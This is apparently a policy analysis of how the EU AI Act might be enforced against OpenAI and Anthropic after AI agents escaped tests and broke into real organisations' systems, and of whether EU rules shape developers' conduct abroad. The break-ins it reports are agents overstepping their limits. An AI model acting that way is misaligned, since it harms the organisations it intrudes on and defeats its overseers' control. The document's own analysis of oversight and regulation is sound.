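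Losing the European market for a model would hurt a developer much more than a fine. If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from the EU and all of it depended on the restricted model, lost sales would exceed the maximum fine in about six weeks. If only half of that EU revenue depended on the model, it would take about three months. A developer might also care about its reputation, particularly with banks and governments that don't want a supplier under investigation. Restricting the model is therefore the Commission's best threat, but it is also the power the Commission has most reason to hesitate to use, because European customers would lose the model too.

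### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, had found the office very cooperative until then.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Failing to publish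 a summary is much easier to prove than failing to control a risk, so the first decisions may well concern copyright and paperwork.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Several Chinese companies were too. The AI Office had found that the documents the two American companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

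The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes Virkkunen telling journalists in Lisbon that these were sent the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the questions were sent in October, perhaps because they were counting the earlier requests. The Commission had both companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

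In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an investigation, although some outlets had described the October requests as one, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

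The Commission is planning a probe but has not concluded that either company broke the Act, and proceedings could end without a penalty.

The questions may also have gone to too few companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google admitted in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission knew of incidents at other developers, but she announced follow-up questions only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

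### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports that he thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believe the rules don't cover testing, and they see this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

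The Commission disagrees. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier made a broader claim, telling AFP that officials can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

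The comparison is sensible as policy, but it has a weak basis in the Act's text. The exemption depends on whether a developer has released the model, not on where a test causes damage, and Article 2 has no clause that ends the exemption when a model escapes. Article 2 denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. The phrase might still help a case against Anthropic, whose testing partner mistakenly gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation. A court could decide that such a test was no longer confined to a laboratory, whatever its organisers intended.

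The Commission has better arguments. The simplest is that a developer may be testing a model it has already released. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If European customers could already use Sol in July, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it.

Another argument is that the Commission could wait until a developer released a model in Europe and then charge it with having ignored what happened in the tests. The break-in would be evidence of poor risk assessment, and officials would not have to show that the test itself was illegal. Article 55 of the European Union regulation requires a developer to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and the word "development" would add little if the law did not apply to anything before release. Recital 114 says developers should evaluate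 models before first placing them on the market and manage risk over a model's whole life. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This seems to be the most promising route, but it reaches only models that developers eventually release in Europe, so a company could avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in the laboratory permanently. Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That advice is reasonable, but following it would not have prevented the summer's break-ins.

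Timing also complicates a fine, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that the Commission can't fine the company for conduct that predates its power to do so. The Commission could answer that the duties had already applied for a year, or it could base its case on what OpenAI did after 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began.

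Even on the Commission's reading, the Act has gaps. The Medicare break-in would fall outside it unless it affected the EU market. Whether the Act covers Anthropic's three cases depends partly on where the victims were, a question the Commission has asked. If officials act only after an escape, European law can make a laboratory safer beforehand only through the fear of a later case.

### Models that a company uses only itself

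The Act may reach some internal deployment. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

On this reading, a developer could come under the Act by running a frontier model only as an internal coding assistant. But the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, or for the developer's own use, in the Union. An assistant that engineers use only in San Francisco does not obviously qualify, though it might if the company let its staff in Dublin use it.

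A developer could avoid the Act by denying its EU offices access to a model until release. This would inconvenience a company with many researchers in Paris much less than one whose main laboratory was there, and few frontier developers have their main laboratory in the EU. So EU law probably constrains internal deployment somewhat, but a determined company could avoid it with little disruption. An American law that applied from the first day of training would be harder to avoid.

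### Staff and self-reporting

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ because they measure different things. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Before August, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AFP more recently reported that the whole office had around 125 staff.

If the Act covers about eighteen models, as CSIS's estimates suggest, the evaluation unit has two people per model. That might be enough to read a developer's safety report carefully, but it isn't enough to repeat the tests. Reviewing the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face break-in would take one official about seven working years, at five minutes per run. In practice officials would use samples and software, but they would still need the company's logs.

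Regulators also need to know when something has gone wrong. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the Commission, held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's members warned that many incidents may go unreported.

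More staff, which Benifei and others have urged, would help, but the office can also draw on the panel's 60 experts and appoint outsiders to evaluate a model. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Whistleblowers may matter most, because an employee who has seen the logs can tell officials which ones to ask for. Fines for misleading answers should discourage lying, but they won't uncover an incident that the company itself has missed.

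Small regulators often rely on companies to report on themselves, and an American office would have to as well, particularly with as little funding as the FRONTIER Act provides. The EU unit's small size is a good reason to expect it to bring few cases at a time, but does less to show that it will bring none.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Critics of the Commission point to the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, as evidence that the EU is retreating. It delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), most of these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

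The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models or the power to fine their developers. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT and Claude appear to be such systems. The office can now inspect the developers of these systems and impose recurring penalties on them. These new powers cover the product and not the underlying model, so they may not help with a break-in during a test, but recurring penalties are harder to ignore than a single fine.

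The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up authorities. Neither reason applies to frontier models, because the Code stands in for the standards and the Commission supervises. Legislators did not use the same amendment to relieve American developers, though they could have.

The EU has been less willing to give victims a remedy. It shelved a plan for AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that Europe lacks these accountability measures. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company will have to rely on older laws, so much of the pressure on developers has to come from the European Commission.

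### Pressure from Washington

President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to raise tensions. He threatened a trade investigation when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million that December under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

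The Commission imposed both fines despite earlier warnings from Washington, so threats do not stop it from acting. They may still affect the size and timing of fines. Outsiders cannot easily measure that effect, because officials can drop a case without leaving a public record.

A frontier AI case might be easier to defend than those were. The Commission sent its requests to Chinese companies too, and American officials are asking similar questions, which makes it harder to call Europe's an attack on American business. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays. Virkkunen told ECO that several states were also investigating. A small fine for poor risk assessment might draw only minor protest.

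If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of a leading American model, the White House could respond with tariffs or restrict European access to the next model, as it did in June for its own reasons. European companies that depended on the model would also object. The Commission is therefore likely to use this power only in a case with clear European victims.

### How long a case would take

Two earlier cases suggest roughly how long enforcement would take. The Commission fined Apple 13 months after opening its case, and X after almost two years. If it opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and moved at a similar pace, it would reach a decision between February and December 2028. By then the developer would have replaced the models involved several times, and it could still appeal. Binding commitments from the developer could come sooner and could also cover future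 models.

Formal proceedings against at least one of the two companies look likely by the middle of 2027. Binding commitments seem a more probable outcome than a large fine, and an order to withdraw a frontier model seems unlikely unless a European organisation suffers serious damage. In the earlier invented example, Europe stayed ahead of the United States as long as its chance of enforcing its law was above 0.45. The real chance is probably higher than that if enforcement means making developers answer questions and accept binding commitments, but probably much lower if it means stopping a dangerous model.

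## Whether European rules change what companies do outside Europe

If the Commission won binding commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic, they would cover models on the European market, but most frontier training takes place in the United States. How much the commitments would benefit people elsewhere depends on whether the companies would also change their conduct outside Europe.

### How a European rule can spread

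In *The Brussels Effect*, Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without using international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules there. In Bradford's theory, once the company has paid to comply, it compares the cost of one standard everywhere with the cost of running two. If one standard is cheaper, it applies the European rule to customers whose own governments never required it, which is called the de facto effect.

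Other governments may then adopt similar rules, which is called the de jure effect. A company that already meets the European standard has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule, because rivals that sell only at home would then bear the cost too. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that some governments copy EU rules because the texts are detailed, exist in several languages and suit countries whose agencies have less expertise.

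Bradford thinks a jurisdiction's rules can change what companies do abroad only if all five of her conditions hold, including a large market and products that are costly to split by region.

The European market is probably large enough that companies would comply with EU rules rather than leave. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimates that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. Its three rough estimates are about 20% based on AI spending, about 22% based on the EU's share of the software market, and 15% based on its share of world output. For the hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion, a share of 15% to 22% would be $3 billion to $4.4 billion a year. Few companies would give that up to avoid reporting requirements. The estimates predate ChatGPT, though, and the spending figure includes some countries outside the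 EU.

The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small compared with the companies it supervises. A company that expects no checks has little reason to change its conduct in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the EU doesn't need the strictest rules on every point, as long as it requires something that others do not. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* warned, while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, that American pressure could push Brussels into further changes. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026) dismissed the final amendment as little more than a way to delay the AI Act. But the delay did not affect the duties on frontier models, which still go beyond American law in places. The clearest example is harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories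 to examine but California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

California's rules are stricter in other areas. They require large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, while it is uncertain how far the AI Act covers such use. Under Bradford's theory, the stricter rule should shape a company's worldwide policy whoever wrote it, so a developer may follow California's rules on some points and the EU's on others.

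Bradford's condition that consumers cannot move away mostly holds. She contrasts consumers with capital, which can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome. A hospital in Lyon cannot relocate to Texas to use a chatbot. A multinational bank has more choice, because its New York office could do the work with a model that the developer had withheld from Europe.

### One model or two

Bradford calls the remaining condition non-divisibility and says it explains more than any other part of the theory. It accounts for why a company follows one rule everywhere but takes advantage of local differences on another. Sometimes the law leaves no choice, since a global merger cannot go ahead in one country and not in another. Sometimes separating products by market is technically difficult, or is possible but would lose the company its economies of scale. Companies may also keep one standard to protect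 their brand, because they don't want some customers to learn that others get better treatment.

With frontier models, scale matters most. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the European duties add $50 million. Training one compliant model for the whole world costs $1.05 billion, while training a separate model for the rest of the world brings the total to $2.05 billion. Training two makes sense only if selling the compliant model outside Europe would lose the company more than $1 billion. Siegmann and Anderljung call this separation "early forking" because the company changes something fundamental early on and then maintains two sets of technology.

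Filters are much cheaper to vary by country than models, because they run alongside the model and a company can use different settings in each place. If a separate European setting costs $1 million, it is worth having whenever using the European filter everywhere would lose the company more than $1 million of sales outside Europe. Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, probably costs far more than a filter and far less than a new model. The same European rule could therefore change products worldwide or only in Europe, depending on whether a developer complies by training a new model, fine-tuning or filtering.

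| European requirement | When the developer acts | Can it limit the change to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| A copyright policy for training data | Before and during training | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the model against theft | As long as copies exist | Hardly, since a thief can take any copy |
| Evaluating the model | Before and after release | Hardly, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
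| Reducing the risks that tests reveal | Training, fine-tuning or filtering | Yes, if it chooses a filter |
| Reporting serious incidents | After an incident | Yes |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | At release or later | Yes |

The AI Act requires developers to reduce risk, the duty that matters most to people who fear a catastrophe, but lets them choose how. If tests show that a model helps hackers too readily, the developer could retrain it, which would protect everyone, or add a filter only for European users.

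A filter that covers only European users may not be enough, however. The Act concerns risks to the EU, and a hacker outside the EU could use the unfiltered version to attack a company in Munich. The Commission could reasonably argue that a developer has not reduced this risk until the filter applies worldwide. The argument is weaker for manipulation, because a filter for European users would protect most of the people the Act is concerned with. No court has ruled on either point. A developer could avoid the question by keeping the model out of Europe, but a hacker abroad could still use it against Europeans.

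Technical non-divisibility also explains why Washington's export order of June 2026, which applied only to foreigners, reached Americans too.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected European rules to change some of what companies do outside Europe. They thought companies would probably apply the rules for "high-risk" AI worldwide in medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less often in credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They thought general-purpose models might also change, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They considered a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws, and they thought China more likely than the United States to copy the European text.

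In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, Alex Engler expected a smaller effect outside Europe because software is far more flexible than factory production. A manufacturer saves money by making everything to one standard, but a firm that builds hiring software could follow the EU's rules for its European clients and skip the expensive parts elsewhere. Engler expected a strong effect on platforms whose users all share one system, such as LinkedIn, and on websites, which would probably tell visitors everywhere that they were talking to a chatbot. He thought phone apps might differ by country.

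Engler's distinction fits frontier models well, though he was not writing about them. A frontier model in training resembles LinkedIn because everyone will share the result, but once customers start using it, it resembles the hiring software because the developer can adjust it for each customer.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the theory of the Brussels effect fits the AI Act. He argues that rules on privacy and hate speech had precedents in older law, whereas AI brings fundamental uncertainty. Companies may also welcome AI regulation because it helps customers trust their products, and the AI market may not end up dominated by a few large companies. He finds the Act procedural and open-ended, which makes it hard to export as a finished standard. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem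 watch one another and copy selectively, and none of them sets the rules for the rest.

Crum's point about market concentration is weak for frontier AI, where a few firms dominate. His point about procedure is stronger, because a law that requires developers to assess their risks can spread worldwide without settling how much risk they may take.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the AI Act will probably have global influence but think this could work against EU aims. The Act follows the model of product safety law, which gives limited protection to fundamental rights, so countries that copied the Act would copy that weakness. Their argument mainly concerns AI used on people, in areas such as policing, and applies less to whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

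Some of the forecasts can be checked now. Legislators did add duties for general-purpose models, as Siegmann and Anderljung thought they might. Engler's forecast about chatbot notices is easy to test by opening the same websites in Paris and Chicago, although an American state law could explain a notice in Chicago. Most of the forecasts about high-risk systems can't be checked until at least December 2027, when the postponed rules start to apply. For frontier models, the best evidence so far is in the safety documents that developers publish.

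### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

It is hard to tell from these documents what caused a change, because the Code, California's law and the companies' earlier promises all encourage similar behavior. But if a signatory began to cover harmful manipulation after the EU published the Code in July 2025, California's law is unlikely to be the reason.

xAI provides the clearest comparison. The company said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Five months later, xAI (2025) published a framework that it said complied with California's law. It covered two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and reproduced the state's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote.

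xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission gained its power to fine. It covers the same four dangers as the Code, including harmful manipulation, and xAI credits the Code in footnotes. The company also promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. That closely follows a measure in the Code, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises as basing go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. The framework isn't limited to Europe, so on paper it applies to xAI's Grok models everywhere and covers their development as well as their release.

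The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement influenced xAI more than its signature did, though the company may just have needed a year to rewrite its policy. The new framework adopts the European categories but is weaker in one respect. The December version allowed xAI to release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. The June sections on those risks contain no such numbers, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether xAI is meeting its own standard.

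Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it writes for regulators. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and its current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic says it is for complying with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first such plan from a major AI company. California did not require the part on manipulation, so Anthropic probably included it because of the EU's Code of Practice. But Anthropic did not add manipulation to the thresholds in its voluntary policy, which suggests that Europe changed what the company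 assesses more than its view of which dangers need the strongest safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no manipulation category in the Preparedness Framework, but did find one in the framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code. Google had signed the Code, but with so little time between the two, it may already have planned the category.

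OpenAI's summary for the EU is about models that the AI Act covers. If the company never sold a model in Europe, its European promises might not apply to that model, though its Californian ones probably would.

Company documents already contained much of what the Code asks for. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched those documents for precedents. For most of the measures in the 16 safety commitments they examined, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not judge whether the companies complied with the Code, and a passage in a policy does not prove that staff follow it. But because several companies had already made similar promises, a promise made after the Code was published in July 2025 is weak evidence of European influence.

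Companies had several reasons for making those earlier promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it said it had long championed the same principles. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who worked on the study with Stelling, described the reports the Code requires on each model as "basically system cards", which are documents on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

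METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a template based mainly on the Code and secondarily on elements common to existing company policies. A developer that used it would be adopting European rules that were partly based on American companies' practices.

The Code therefore seems to have widened the list of risks that some American developers assess, and they haven't limited those assessments to Europe. It is much less clear whether the Code also changed how they train their models, since a company can add a risk category to its framework without changing its training.

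### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often treated Europe separately when they release products.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a reduced version in March 2025 | Data protection |
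| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | The September 2024 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta's complaint that European regulation was unpredictable |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch | OpenAI cited no particular law |

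None of these delays resulted from the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. The delays are good evidence that companies can easily stagger releases by region, and that they sometimes would rather release late in Europe than change a product for everyone. They provide little evidence about training, because a developer can delay a model in Europe without building a different one.

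The Llama licence shows how precisely a developer can divide its market. Europeans had no right to build with the models, but they could still use products that others had built with them. European users could therefore still face risks from the models, while European companies lost the business of building on them.

During a dispute in Italy, OpenAI made one change worldwide and another only in Europe. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. Before returning, it gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. It also created a form that let Europeans, including people who did not use ChatGPT, object to the use of their personal data. OpenAI may have been planning the worldwide setting anyway, but the case suggests that the cost of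 each change matters more than the location of the regulator. A setting in an app is easy to offer to everyone, while a legal right to object can create costs that a company would rather limit to Europe.

After the June export order, developers may treat the American market separately more often than the European one. If either government's rules lead developers to offer their best models at home first, European rules will have less influence over those models.

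### Whether American lawmakers borrowed from Brussels

The American and European texts have similar structures, though their wording is less alike. Both require large developers to write a safety plan and report serious incidents. California's law also covers whistleblower protection, which METR lists among the subjects in the Code.

| | EU texts | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
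| Threshold for the most capable models | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Name for the main danger | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Scale of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |

American legislators appear to have borrowed mostly from each other. Their threshold comes from Biden's order. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", and the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase and figures. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that Californian rules could shape federal ones in a "California Effect", and this fits the evidence here better than a Brussels Effect does.

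Politicians also credited American sources for these laws. Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as following the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that it built on California's framework. Politicians may have preferred not to mention the EU while the Trump administration was attacking European rules, so their silence does not prove that they ignored it, but the wording of the laws supports their account.

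American companies have also lobbied at home for rules like those they already follow, as Bradford's theory predicts. Anthropic has called for transparency rules that apply only to the largest developers, and OpenAI has made separate requests to Congress. But the companies were publishing safety frameworks before the AI Act's duties applied to them, so they may be trying to turn their own practices into law regardless of European rules.

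The similarities probably come from those company practices and from the exchange of experts and ideas across the Atlantic. This seems closer to Crum's account of governments learning from each other than to Bradford's account of one government setting the standard.

European influence is easier to see in laws on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, a term the AI Act also uses, although the state postponed the law before it took effect. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 with a similar category of "high-impact" systems. But for the most capable models, the Korean government chose the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

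### Data protection as a precedent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the best-studied example of the Brussels Effect. Many websites worldwide now ask for consent to cookies. Crum notes that the GDPR also inspired laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a survey in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million complying with it, and 9% expected to spend more.

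Even so, companies treated European users separately when it was in their interest. Shortly before the law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which meant the law would not cover them. Several American newspapers blocked European readers.

The comparison with the AI Act fails in three important ways:

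- **Data transfers.** The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. A government that passes a similar law may therefore win easier access to European data for its companies. The AI Act offers no such reward, so other governments have less reason to copy it.
- **Reach.** The GDPR applies to organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Siegmann and Anderljung judged the AI Act's territorial scope to be narrower.
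- **Penalties.** The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, credits the size of the GDPR's fines with getting the attention of company boards. These can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, compared with 3% for developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Act has an advantage over the GDPR in changing what companies do outside Europe. A company can store Europeans' data separately, but it can't easily remove the effect of a European rule from a model it has already trained. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to how governments will respond to the AI Act than to how the Act will affect training.

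### What would show that a training decision had changed

A developer in San Francisco might cancel a training run, leave a collection of books out of its data or spend three more months on safety training. Even if its safety framework uses the Code's vocabulary, that would not establish that a European rule caused the decision.

The strongest evidence that European rules changed a company's conduct outside Europe would be internal records, written before the company made its decision, that cite a European duty as a reason for it. The Commission can request such documents from a developer, and employees can submit them through its whistleblower channel. Records written afterwards would be much less convincing, because a company under investigation has a reason to say that it took the law seriously.

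Copyright is probably the easiest place to look for this effect. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, while American courts are still working out how much copying fair use allows. If a developer left reserved works out of a model trained in the United States for worldwide use, European law would have changed an American training run. An investigator would have to show that the developer would not have left them out anyway. Anthropic, for example, says its web crawler already respects the industry's standard technical signals.

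To measure changes in safety, researchers could test successive models for manipulation through an American account, and ask the developer to switch off its filters. If any improvement disappeared without the filters, the company had probably not changed the model itself. Models with downloadable weights would be easier to examine because researchers can run them without the company's filters. If the weights had improved, researchers would still need to compare the developer with one that had not signed the safety chapter. Meta is the natural choice, but it also sells in Europe and has to meet the Act's general duties, so any difference would show the effect of the Code, not of the Act as a whole.

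A Commission case could produce clearer evidence. If a developer accepted a binding commitment to add a particular safety test during training, and applied it to the single model it sells worldwide, outsiders could compare that model's training with its predecessor's. The commitment would have to concern training, because reporting incidents faster or filtering European requests would not change the model sold elsewhere.
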